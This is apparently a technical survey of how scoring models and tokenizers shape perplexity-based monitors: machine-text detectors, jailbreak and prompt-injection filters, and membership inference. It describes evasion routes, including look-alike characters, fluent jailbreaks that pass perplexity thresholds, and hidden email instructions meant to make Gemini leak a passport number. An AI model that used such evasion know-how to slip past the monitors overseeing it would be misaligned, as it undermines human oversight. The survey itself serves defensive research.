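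Wang and colleagues' evidence is indirect. Biomedical answers were the hardest of the seven datasets for 12 of the 15 scores they tested, but these answers were also by far the shortest texts, and they didn't publish false-positive rates by dataset. Tuning the scoring model on text from the field, as in DivScore, may help, though possibly for reasons unrelated to terminology.

There is clearer evidence for academic prose in general. Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, had an average log-perplexity of 2.34 in the test by Al Ali and colleagues, well below the 3.19 of the schoolchildren's essays. GPT-4o's imitations of Czech books and newspapers averaged 2.14. Plagramme wrongly flagged only 4% of a sample of these abstracts, so human abstracts are recognisable, but log-perplexity alone is a poor way to recognise them. (Prompt filters instead tend to flag code and mathematics.)

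### One threshold, unequal error rates

The figures from Al Ali and colleagues are enough to estimate how often a single threshold would flag different groups' writing. Suppose a detector flags any text whose log-perplexity under Llama 3.2 1B is below a threshold. The threshold is 2.27 for English, which flags 5% of the American pupils' essays, and 2.38 for Czech, which flags 5% of the native pupils' essays. The last column assumes that each group's scores are normally distributed.

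| Human writing | Average log-perplexity | Standard deviation | Estimated share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: American pupils | 2.99 | 0.44 | 5% |
| English: TOEFL essays | 2.50 | 0.39 | 27% |
| Czech: native pupils | 3.19 | 0.49 | 5% |
| Czech: learners | 3.48 | 0.57 | 3% |
| Czech: online news | 2.82 | 0.36 | 11% |
| Czech: Wikipedia | 2.40 | 0.30 | 48% |
| Czech: thesis abstracts | 2.34 | 0.36 | 55% |

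A school that used this detector on its pupils' essays would expect to accuse one honest writer in 20, but a university that used the same Czech threshold on thesis abstracts would accuse more than half of its honest writers.

Changing the scoring model can make the inequality worse, even if the monitor adjusts the threshold. Suppose a new model predicts all human writing better, and lowers the average by 0.3 for the American pupils but by 0.6 for the TOEFL essays. With the old threshold, the detector would flag about 17% of the American essays and 83% of the TOEFL ones. Recalibrating on American essays alone would bring their rate back to 5%, but 57% of the TOEFL essays would still be flagged, twice as many as before the change. The monitor would discover this only by testing the new model on learners' essays.

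Testing a monitor therefore requires enough human texts from each group whose writing it will check to measure a low false-positive rate. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, compares texts by demographic group, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic. Each writer belongs to a group in every one of these categories.

Separate thresholds would even out the error rates, but they require knowing which group each writer belongs to. Otherwise, the monitor can set a single threshold that protects the group most at risk of being wrongly flagged. In the Czech example, flagging only 5% of thesis abstracts would mean lowering the threshold from 2.38 to 1.75. The detector would then catch 9% of GPT-4o's imitations of books and newspapers, down from about 80%.

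## What does the tokenizer change?

A scoring model from another family usually comes with its own tokenizer, which splits text differently. Many scores are averages over tokens, so they can change even if the two models assign a text the same probability.

Suppose two scoring models give the same 60-byte sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, so each needs 40 bits to encode it. One tokenizer splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 16.

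| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 40 | 40 |
| Tokens | 10 | 16 |
| Bits per token | 4 | 2.5 |
| Perplexity | 16 | about 5.7 |
| Bits per byte | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a perplexity threshold of 10, a prompt filter blocks the sentence under the first model and lets it through under the second. A machine-text detector with the same threshold flags it only under the second. Both models assign the sentence the same probability, so the results differ only because the number of tokens differs.

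Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. A larger vocabulary usually contains longer tokens, so the same text needs fewer of them. Replacing an old scoring model with a new one will therefore usually spread the text's total negative log-likelihood over fewer tokens, which raises the perplexity unless the new model predicts the text better.

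### Dividing by bytes or words

The usual remedy is to divide the total by a length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Biderman and colleagues describe three such measures: bits per byte, byte-level perplexity and word-level perplexity. Byte-level perplexity is 2 raised to the number of bits per byte, here about 1.6. Word-level perplexity uses the number of words instead, which software can count by splitting the text at spaces. If the example sentence has eight words, both models average 5 bits per word, which gives a word-level perplexity of 32.

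Neither words nor bytes suit every language as a unit. Chinese has no spaces between words, which makes words harder to count. In UTF-8, the standard way to store text, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Hindi character three, so a threshold in bits per byte that suits English won't suit Hindi. Token counts vary even more, since the same content can need up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others.

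Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, call dividing by bytes only a partial solution and prefer to give all models the same vocabulary. They did this for the six models they trained, and recommend bits per byte for comparing models with different vocabularies. A monitor that relies on published models can keep the vocabulary the same only by picking models that already share a tokenizer.

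### Why bits per byte isn't neutral

In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo tested bits per byte on untrained models. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary of V tokens, so encoding each token takes about log₂ V bits. If bits per byte were independent of the tokenizer, all untrained models would have the same score.

They used byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common method that starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The table shows three of the vocabulary sizes they tried on English web text.

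| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 5.1 | 3.93 |

A larger vocabulary increases the bits needed per token but reduces the number of tokens. The two effects don't cancel, and the score is best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size depends on the text. It was about 8,300 for computer code, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and on Chinese the score was still falling or flat at a million. The tokenization algorithm also affects the score. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text, again with no model training.

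An untrained model gives common English a higher probability than gibberish, purely because BPE turns common strings into single tokens. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the untrained model's loss is 10 bits per token. If " the" is a single token, its loss is 10 bits, while a rare four-letter string that needs four tokens has a loss of 40 bits.

Schaeffer and Koyejo then ask whether any other metric could be neutral. They want three properties:

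1. For a given tokenizer, only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score.
2. If two models agree on the probability of every text, their scores are equal, even if one tokenizer cuts the text into more pieces than the other.
3. Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

No metric has all three properties if the untrained models make different predictions. Suppose real text follows the predictions of untrained model A exactly. By the first property, A scores better than every other model that uses its tokenizer, including one that copies the predictions of untrained model B. By the second property, that copy scores the same as B. So A scores better than B, which contradicts the third property.

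Bits per byte has the first two properties but lacks the third. Subtracting the score of an untrained model with the same tokenizer adds the third property but removes the second. The unigram-normalised loss, which compares each token's probability with how often that token occurs overall, also lacks the second property.

Earlier work supported the unigram-normalised loss by reporting that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. However, the models compared ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, and larger models do better on both metrics. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the average difference between model sizes, the correlation fell to 0.057. A developer may therefore choose a different tokenizer depending on which metric they use.

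### Ranking texts with one scoring model

This critique is about comparing models. A monitor that keeps one scoring model compares texts using the same vocabulary, so an advantage for one vocabulary over another doesn't matter.

It does matter that some texts split into more tokens than others. Under an untrained model, every text has the same perplexity, V, so perplexity can't separate texts, but bits per byte can because it is proportional to the number of tokens per byte. A random string of characters typically breaks into many short tokens, so a filter might catch it even with an untrained model. This advantage from the tokenizer is useful in a prompt filter, though it makes a comparison of models unfair.

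The unit can also reverse the order of two texts under a trained model. The numbers here are invented.

| Text | Bytes | Tokens | Total bits | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 60 | 12 | 36 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Prose full of rare names | 60 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.83 |

The plain prose is more surprising per token, and the prose with rare names is more surprising per byte. A detector that flags low scores would therefore flag the prose with rare names first if it scores per token, and the plain prose first if it scores per byte. No theorem shows which unit is better for detection, but a monitor can test both on labelled examples.

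However, bits per byte is a poor guide to choosing a scoring model. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that had the same number of layers and were trained on the same documents, but with 85 different tokenizers. Lower bits per byte should go with higher benchmark scores, so a strong relationship would give a correlation near −1. The correlations ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on mathematics problems. They didn't measure detection, but the experiments with small scoring models had already shown that better prediction doesn't always mean better detection.

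Token counts can also bias a model that classifies texts by answering a question. In one test, *CrisisFake* asks a language model whether a post is human or AI-written and compares the total log-probabilities of the answers "HUMAN" and "AI". If a tokenizer splits "HUMAN" into two tokens and keeps "AI" whole, an untrained model would choose "AI" for every post, because the second token adds another negative log-probability to the total for "HUMAN". The bias would be the same for all posts, so it would make the threshold wrong without changing how the posts are ranked.

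### Which scores survive a change of tokenizer?

We can compare two models with different tokenizers by the total log-probability they give a text. Scores that average over tokens or select some of them don't allow this. Suppose the first model in the opening example assigns 12 and 10 bits to two rare words, 3 bits each to two others, and 2 bits each to the remaining six. The second model splits the first rare word into pieces of 5, 4 and 3 bits, the second into pieces of 4, 3 and 3 bits, and each 3-bit word into pieces of 2 and 1 bits. Both totals are still 40 bits.

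| Score | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 40 | 40 |
| Average bits per token | 4 | 2.5 |
| Average bits over the least likely 20% of tokens | 11 | 4.3 |
| Text inside a ten-token window | 60 bytes | about 38 bytes |

The third row shows the quantity that Min-K% uses, a membership inference method based only on a text's least likely tokens. This quantity changes far more with the tokenizer than the ordinary average does, because splitting a rare word spreads its surprise over several tokens. Min-K%++ standardises each token's log-probability against the alternatives at the same position, but it still selects from a different set of tokens under each tokenizer. The quantity in the last row affects prompt filters that score a fixed number of tokens at a time.

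Average token rank and entropy also depend on the tokenizer. After "infarc", the rest of "infarction" is nearly certain, so a tokenizer that splits the word there adds a token with a rank of 1 and almost no entropy. The averages then differ from those of a model whose tokenizer keeps the word whole, even if both models predict the word equally well.

The total also has a weakness, because one string can correspond to many token sequences. A model could produce "cat" as a single token, as "c" followed by "at", or letter by letter. The exact probability of the string is the sum over all these sequences, but software normally scores only the one that the tokenizer produces. If that sequence has a probability of 1/16 and two others have 1/64 each, the software reports 4 bits, but the exact total is about 3.4.

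The standard sequence usually accounts for almost all of the probability. Schaeffer and Koyejo list two exceptions, text unlike the training data and text with long, complex words. Prompt filters are designed to catch unusual text, so this error may affect them more than a benchmark of ordinary prose would suggest.

Biderman and colleagues warn that when a model scores only the continuation of a prompt, tokenizing the two separately can give different tokens from tokenizing them together. A space at the end of the prompt, for example, might become a separate token instead of joining the next word. Their evaluation software moves such spaces to the start of the continuation, and a monitor that scores a reply given its prompt should do the same.

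### Why cross-perplexity needs a shared vocabulary

Hans and colleagues require the two models in Binoculars to share a tokenizer because of its denominator, cross-perplexity. At each position, cross-perplexity multiplies one model's probability for every possible next token by the other model's log-probability for the same token. If one vocabulary contains "playground" and the other only "play" and "ground", the second model has no log-probability for "playground" as a single token, so the product can't be computed. Wang and colleagues show that the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT with two models contains the same cross-entropy, so the requirement applies there too.

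A mismatch may not produce an error message. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) presents HT-MIA, a membership inference attack on fine-tuned models. The attack takes the tokens to which the target model gives the lowest probability and counts how often the target gives them a higher probability than a reference model does. The table shows its AUROC on two targets fine-tuned on clinical notes.

| Reference model | Target: Qwen3-0.6B | Target: GPT-2 |
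|---|---|---|
| The target before fine-tuning | 0.884 | 0.698 |
| A different model with the same tokenizer | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| A model with a different tokenizer | 0.525 | 0.600 |

When the reference model used a different tokenizer, the attack also caught no members at a 1% false-positive rate. But the experiment gave both models the token numbers produced by the target's tokenizer. The number for "seizure" in one vocabulary might stand for a bracket in the other, so the reference model received scrambled text. The result therefore shows the effect of skipping the alignment, not whether such a model can serve as a reference. Someone who saw only the 0.525 might conclude that the target had memorised nothing.

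In two-model scores that use only totals, such as the implicit reward, the two models can use different tokenizers. This includes the Ratio attack, a baseline in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, which divides the target's total by the reference model's total. If software reports per-token averages instead, multiplying each average by that model's token count gives the total.

### Edits that change the tokens

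The tokenizer can make a detector's score unreliable even if the scoring model stays the same. According to *NormDetect* (2026), any edit that changes how the text splits into tokens also changes the score, and look-alike characters can fool machine-text detectors. Replacing the "a" in "bank" with the Cyrillic "а" leaves the word looking the same to a reader, but the tokenizer splits it into rarer tokens, which the scoring model gives low probabilities. A few such changes can make machine text look as surprising as human writing.

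A monitor can convert look-alike characters back to ordinary ones before scoring. *NormDetect* does this, then adds a trained component to detect machine text that conversion alone doesn't expose. Byte-level language models would avoid the tokenizer, but the model pairs in current detectors all use tokens.

### Aligning words and rescaling scores

One way to compare models with different tokenizers is to combine their scores word by word. *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) does this to find false statements in chatbots' answers. The idea is that a model trained on Spanish text should give a lower probability than other models to a mistake about a Spanish king. The method therefore has to compare the probabilities of the same word across models that split it into different tokens.

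For each word, they take the highest perplexity among its tokens. They reject the average because the first piece of a word is usually the hardest to predict and the rest are easy, so an average would favour models that split words into more pieces. That objection is sound, but the maximum can favour those models too. The rare word in the earlier example has 12 bits of surprisal as one token, or 5, 4 and 3 bits when split into three. Splitting it lowers the average from 12 to 4 and the maximum from 12 to 5, while the sum stays at 12. The maximum is a good substitute for the sum only if nearly all the surprisal falls on one piece.

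Adding up the bits in each word is therefore better for most monitoring scores. It is still slightly inexact for single words, because many tokenizers attach a space to the start of the following word. The probability that "play" ends there, instead of continuing as "playing", then counts towards the next word. These errors cancel in the total for the whole text.

Word alignment doesn't correct for one model giving higher perplexity than another across all text. To correct for this, Creo and colleagues assume that the user's question contains no false statements, and shift and rescale each model's scores so that those on the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They leave out up to the first five tokens of the question, where perplexity tends to be high because the model has little context. They then apply the same adjustment to the answer. Suppose one model averages 4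 on the question with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Scores of 10 and 5 on the same word in the answer both become 3.

The evidence for the whole method is weak. The passages it marked as false overlapped with those marked by human annotators by about 0.3 on average over 14 languages, where 1 is perfect agreement. Marking every word as false also gives about 0.3. The method's scores did correlate with the annotations, by 0.11 to 0.42, whereas marking every word gives a correlation of zero. The published results are for the complete method, so they don't show how much the rescaling contributed.

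A monitor could rescale its scores in a similar way, using a set of human texts, so that the average human text scores 0 under every scoring model. This would put the thresholds on a common scale, but it can't improve a detector's AUROC. It also corrects only the average, so switching models could still disadvantage some groups of writers, such as language learners.

A more thorough solution is to convert token probabilities into exact probabilities for each byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo list several methods that do this. After the conversion, every model has the same 256 possible next symbols, so in principle one could compute cross-perplexity for any two models. Doing so would take more computation than an ordinary run, and the published thresholds for Binoculars would no longer apply.

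### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on membership inference is *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers* by Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021). They trained small models to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, using vocabularies of 611 to 18,336 tokens. Each model trained on half of about 367,000 examples. A simple attack then classified examples with a low loss as members of the training set.

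The attack's AUROC rose steadily with vocabulary size for all three types of model tested. A larger vocabulary also adds parameters, but larger vocabularies still led to more memorisation in models with roughly the same number of parameters.

Kharitonov and colleagues suspect that a larger BPE vocabulary makes memorisation easier because it turns each example into fewer tokens. To test this, they doubled the vocabulary without shortening the sequences, by randomly replacing each occurrence of every token with one of two variants, so that "cat" became "cat1" or "cat2". At first this made it harder for a model to memorise random labels, whereas ordinary BPE growth made it easier. The result is evidence against vocabulary size as the explanation, but it supports sequence length only by elimination.

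In these experiments the target model is also the scoring model, so the new tokenizer changes both what the model memorises and how the attack measures it. A monitor can't change the tokenizer of an existing target. The finding matters more for comparing targets, because a model with a larger vocabulary may be easier to attack for that reason alone. It may not carry over to current language models, which have much larger vocabularies and are trained on most of their data only once, while these small models were trained on theirs 100 times.

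*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) studies whether a dataset was among the texts used to build a tokenizer. The attacks use distinctive tokens in the vocabulary and don't need the language model's probabilities. They work better on larger vocabularies, but this doesn't show how a tokenizer affects a scoring model.

No published experiment on machine-text detection or prompt filtering appears to have changed only the tokenizer. This is a serious gap, because tokenizers are often shared within a model family and usually differ between families. Tokenizers could therefore explain part of Wang and colleagues' finding that family mattered more than size.

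*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 language models with different tokenizers but the same design, training data, training budget and initial parameters. To test how the tokenizer affects detection, a researcher could score one set of human and machine texts with all 14 models, both per token and per byte, and compare the AUROC and the detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

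Even this comparison would be flawed. All 14 models were trained on the same number of tokens, so those with longer tokens were trained on more text, and the amount of training also affects detection. The release includes eight more models that vary the random seed, the model size or the amount of training text, which would help estimate the size of that effect.

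## Which model should judge whether a prompt is abnormal?

Perplexity filters are designed to catch machine-optimised gibberish, which almost any language model can recognise. The choice of scoring model matters more for ordinary prompts, because it affects how many the filter wrongly flags. Whichever model is used, the filter does little to stop harmful prompts written in normal prose.

A monitor's operator can set the threshold for a whole-prompt or windowed filter by scoring a collection of ordinary prompts and choosing the maximum share to flag. With 10,000 prompts and a limit of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th highest score. This requires no examples of attacks, but the limit holds only for traffic that resembles the collection.

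### Why gibberish stands out

An optimiser that builds an attack string picks each token for its effect on the chatbot's answer, whether or not it fits the words before it. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats these tokens as drawn uniformly at random from the printable part of the vocabulary. If there are 50,000 printable tokens, no scoring model can average fewer than log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits per token on such random text. A better language model lowers the scores of ordinary prompts but can't bring the average for random text below this floor. Real attack strings aren't perfectly random, so the floor is only approximate for them.

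Suppose a 12-token request averages 5 bits per token and is followed by a 20-token attack string that averages 15.6. The whole prompt then averages 11.6 bits per token, a perplexity of about 3,000, compared with 32 for the request alone.

Hu and colleagues' method labels each token as normal or adversarial. It compares the token's probability under the scoring model with its probability under a random draw, and adds a fixed penalty each time the label changes. By default, the penalty is about 29 bits, and each adversarial label gets a bonus of 1.4 bits. Labeling a single rare name with 25 bits of surprise as adversarial gains about 11 bits, but requires two label changes with a total penalty of about 58 bits, so the method labels the name normal. A run of 20 tokens at the end of the prompt, with 19 bits of surprise each, gains about 97 bits and needs only one change, so the method flags it.

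The method separated 107 attacked prompts from 107 plain requests without an error with each of eight scoring models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 2 with 13 billion. The larger models were better only at finding where the attack string began and ended. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between the flagged tokens and the real string was about 0.95 with the GPT-2 models and above 0.99 with the Llama models.

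The scores were all perfect, so they can't show differences between the models. The test was also easy, because the unattacked prompts were all plain English requests from the same source as the attacked ones, with no code, foreign languages or one-word replies.

### The chatbot as its own filter

Jain and colleagues had each chat model score its own prompts. They took their thresholds from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and counted false alarms on ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The table shows the share of those instructions that each filter flagged.

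| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The windowed filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts on average, but it flagged more than six times as many with Guanaco as with ChatGLM.

The method of setting thresholds may account for part of that range. Each threshold is the highest score any AdvBench request received, so it depends on a single request. If one oddly worded request scored unusually high with ChatGLM, that model's threshold would rise and it would raise fewer false alarms on other prompts. It would be fairer to set each model's threshold to flag the same share of ordinary prompts and then compare how many attacks each catches. The filter blocked nearly all the attacks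 with all five models, so these results can't show which model is the best detector.

### A separate GPT-2

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to score prompts meant for other models. They generated 1,407 attack prompts by optimisation and added 79 human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's refusals). For comparison, they collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including chat messages, questions about passages, programming tasks and instructions.

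Nearly 90% of the optimised prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2. However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, particularly ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no perplexity, presumably because GPT-2 had no earlier text from which to predict the first token.

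The attacks were longer than these short messages, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and token count together. They evaluated it with F2, which counts a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms)

| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 0.833 | 0.870 |
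| Perplexity above 1,000 | 0.872 | 0.916 |
| Perplexity and length | 0.942 | 0.991 |

The classifier caught 355 optimised attacks in the test set and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. A table in the paper also lists four optimised attacks that the classifier missed, but according to the text, every miss was a human-written jailbreak.

Alon and Kamfonas don't state a false-positive rate for ordinary prompts, but their F2 scores limit how high it could be. The test set contained about 26,000 ordinary prompts. The filter with a threshold of 400 scored 0.870, so even if it caught every optimised attack, it raised at most about 270 false alarms, or 1% of the ordinary prompts. By the same calculation, the two-feature classifier raised at most 17.

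The much lower false-alarm rate here, 1% against Jain and colleagues' 6%, doesn't show that GPT-2 is the better scoring model. The two studies set their thresholds differently, and two-thirds of Alon and Kamfonas's ordinary prompts came from a single collection of instructions. Even 1% may be too high. In this test set, it would mean 270 false alarms, more than four in ten of all flags, and that share would be larger in real traffic if attacks are rarer there, as they may well be.

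The length feature also relies on the format of these attacks, which add a string to a short request. If the same string followed a long document, it would barely raise the prompt's average, and a classifier trained on short requests would probably miss it. A windowed score could still detect it.

### Six scoring models on harder prompts

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested filters on 1,012 attacks from five families, most of them designed to read more naturally than gibberish. They scored the prompts with six chat models and, for each model, chose 1,012 benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. Half of the benign prompts came from a multilingual set of questions and half from a collection of instructions. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity had to fail as a filter, and its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51.

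They also tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, and a running sum of entropy. For the running sum, the method takes the entropy at each user token, subtracts the median entropy of the system prompt (the fixed instructions that a developer places before every conversation), and divides by a measure of the spread. It adds up the results token by token, resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and flags the prompt if the sum crosses a threshold. Values of 1, −2, 1, 2 and 1 give sums of 1, 0, 1, 3 and 4, so a threshold of 3.5 would flag the prompt at the fifth token. A long stretch of raised entropy therefore affects the sum much more than a single surprising word does.

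| Scoring model | Best window, tokens | AUROC, best window | AUROC, running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 10 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The windowed AUROC varies by 0.14 between scoring models, and the larger model in a family isn't reliably better. Vicuna is a Llama model with further training and the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference between those two families. But the benign prompts and system prompts differ from model to model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring model.

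The running sum narrows the range to 0.09. Its advantage comes from summing rather than from entropy, since a running sum of each token's negative log-probability did even better with Llama 2 7B (AUROC 0.92).

Windows of 20 tokens gave the lowest F1 with all six models. But 20 was the best size in Google DeepMind's tests, and Jain and colleagues found 10 best on average. The studies used different attacks and scoring models, so a window size published in one study may not suit another monitor.

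These filters would still produce many false alarms. At the threshold that maximised F1 for Llama 2 7B, about 20% of the prompts the running sum flagged were benign. Given the F1 of 0.82, this implies that it flagged roughly one in five of all the benign prompts. Those prompts were deliberately hard to classify, but no service could refuse that many benign prompts.

A filter with this error rate can still select prompts for a second check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used the running sum to choose which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. In a stream of 17,297 prompts with 724 attacks, this reduced the number of prompts Llama Guard processed by 42%, and F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard alone. The best windowed filter reduced the number by only 18%.

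### The protected model or a separate one?

Self-scoring takes almost no extra computation, because the chatbot already produces the probabilities when it processes the prompt. A separate scorer needs its own run, but it can be very small. Hu and colleagues report that the smallest GPT-2 needs less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary processor. A separate scorer can also reject a prompt before the larger model runs. A company that builds on someone else's chatbot may have to use one, since many APIs don't return probabilities for the user's text.

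A small old model is probably a worse fit for varied traffic. GPT-2 learned mainly from English web pages, and the ordinary prompts to which it gave high perplexity included code and other languages. In the related task of detecting machine-written text, *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) replaced GPT-Neo with GPT-2 as its scoring model. The detector's false-positive rate rose by about six percentage points, and its results on multilingual text got noticeably worse.

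A modern chatbot has seen far more code and languages, so its scores for such prompts should be lower, but the problem remains. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that one threshold may not suit every topic even for Gemini, although Google DeepMind didn't measure how often code or mathematics triggers a false alarm. A monitor could measure how often this happens by scoring a sample of each kind of prompt separately.

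As with machine-text detectors, a new scoring model needs a new threshold. Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000 applies to whole-prompt perplexity under GPT-2, and nothing suggests that it suits a current chatbot. Jain and colleagues set a new threshold for each model, and so did Alshaalan and Rodrigues.

Measuring entropy relative to the system prompt puts different models on a more similar scale, but it doesn't make their settings interchangeable. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues subtracted 0.5 from the running sum at every token, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 with Llama 2 7B and from 0.82 to 0.73 with Vicuna 7B.

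A separate scorer is better suited to services that update their chatbot often, because with self-scoring every update also replaces the scoring model and requires a new threshold. A separate scorer can stay the same through many updates, so its threshold needs to change only when the traffic does. Recalibration is easy either way if the operator has kept a representative set of ordinary prompts, since the operator only has to score them again.

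None of these studies compares self-scoring with a small separate scorer on the same attacks and the same ordinary prompts at an equal false-positive rate. Hu and colleagues come closest in their tests on attacks, but they left out ordinary traffic. A useful test would include code, several languages and very short messages, and report the false positives for each.

### When the harmful prompt is fluent

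Jain and colleagues deliberately set their thresholds so that every harmful request in AdvBench passed. A plainly worded harmful request isn't abnormal as text, and the chatbot is supposed to refuse it because of its own training. The filter is meant to detect signs that someone has tampered with a prompt, and a jailbreak in ordinary prose has no such signs.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited jailbreak defences using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-play scenarios and hypothetical questions. Testing a perplexity filter with six open models and five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The perplexity score flagged none of the records, although 346 (11.5%) were successful jailbreaks.

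The 3,000 records contain much less evidence than their number suggests. A prompt that doesn't reach the lowest threshold can't reach the other four, so the five thresholds aren't separate tests. The audit doesn't name the scoring model, but there were only 100 different scores if one model scored all the prompts, or 600 if each chatbot scored its own.

The 11.5% success rate mainly reflects which chatbots were in the sample. IBM's Granite 4.1 accounts for 260 of the 346 successes, while two of the six chatbots had none. The success rate without any defence was 13.3%. The perplexity score can't explain the small difference, because it never triggered a flag. However, the audit reports that a separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 records. That rule may have stopped some jailbreaks, or the chatbots' answers may have varied between runs.

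Pratap and colleagues conclude that the attacks score at or below the level of benign prompts, so no threshold could work. That is plausible, and it would explain why Alon and Kamfonas missed the 23 human-written jailbreaks. But Pratap and colleagues publish no perplexity values and no benign comparison set, so their audit shows only that these five thresholds failed. Many of the prompts had also circulated publicly, so a recent scoring model may have been trained on them, which would lower their perplexity further.

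Changing the scoring model can't help distinguish a nurse from a poisoner if both ask in the same words which medicines are dangerous together, because any given model gives identical prompts the same score. Where the wording does differ, a model trained only on a service's normal traffic might assign somewhat high perplexity to a jailbreak script, but it would assign equally high perplexity to a harmless user's questions about an unusual hobby.

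Telling these two apart requires comparing how likely the text is among harmful prompts with how likely it is among ordinary ones, as in the ideal test for machine-written text. Estimating the first likelihood requires examples of harmful prompts, which in effect makes the method a trained classifier instead of a perplexity filter.

Fluent prompts that an optimiser produced can still contain a detectable shift. The attacks in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test had normal perplexity overall, but the running sum separated them from benign prompts fairly well. There is no reason to expect the same shift in a jailbreak that one person wrote from beginning to end.

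Google DeepMind's tests show how much more a model can detect by assessing a prompt's meaning than by measuring its perplexity. The attacks were instructions hidden in emails, intended to make Gemini reveal a user's passport number. One method was a perplexity filter that scored only the email, with a threshold that flagged 1% of benign emails. In the other, Gemini read the prompt and answered whether it contained hidden instructions. The table gives the share of attacks each method detected on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

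| Attack | Perplexity filter | Asking Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Beam Search) | 69% | 100% |
| Readable text (Actor Critic) | 0% | 100% |
| Readable text (TAP) | 0% | 98.7% |

When asked to judge the prompts, Gemini wrongly flagged 2% of benign emails. In the test with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, asking the model detected between 65% and 88% of each kind of attack and flagged no benign emails, while the perplexity filter again caught only gibberish. The attackers hadn't adapted their prompts to either method, so these rates are probably optimistic. Asking also requires an additional call to the model, whereas the perplexity score takes almost no extra compute.

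A filter can also examine the chatbot's reply instead of the prompt. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, by Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, measures how uncertain the chatbot is while it writes its reply, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. This method still uses a model's probabilities, but they have to come from the chatbot being protected, because no other model's uncertainty describes that reply in the same way.

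## Which reference model makes membership inference work?

In membership inference, the target model is fixed, but the monitor can choose the reference model. For a fine-tuned target, the checkpoint from before fine-tuning is usually a good reference. For models trained on most of their data only once, tests that use ready-made references do little better than guessing, and the test is still weak even with 128 references built for the purpose.

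### Why low loss isn't enough

Suppose a target model trained on two of the four texts below. The losses are invented and in bits per token.

| Text | In the training data? | Target's loss | Reference's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast A | Yes | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Weather forecast B | No | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Lab notes A | Yes | 3.6 | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| Lab notes B | No | 4.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 |

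A membership test that uses only the target model's loss ranks forecast B far above lab notes A as a likely training text, although the target trained on the notes and not on the forecast. The forecast gets a low loss because forecasts are easy for any model to predict. Subtracting the reference model's loss from the target's puts both training texts above the two texts the target did not train on.

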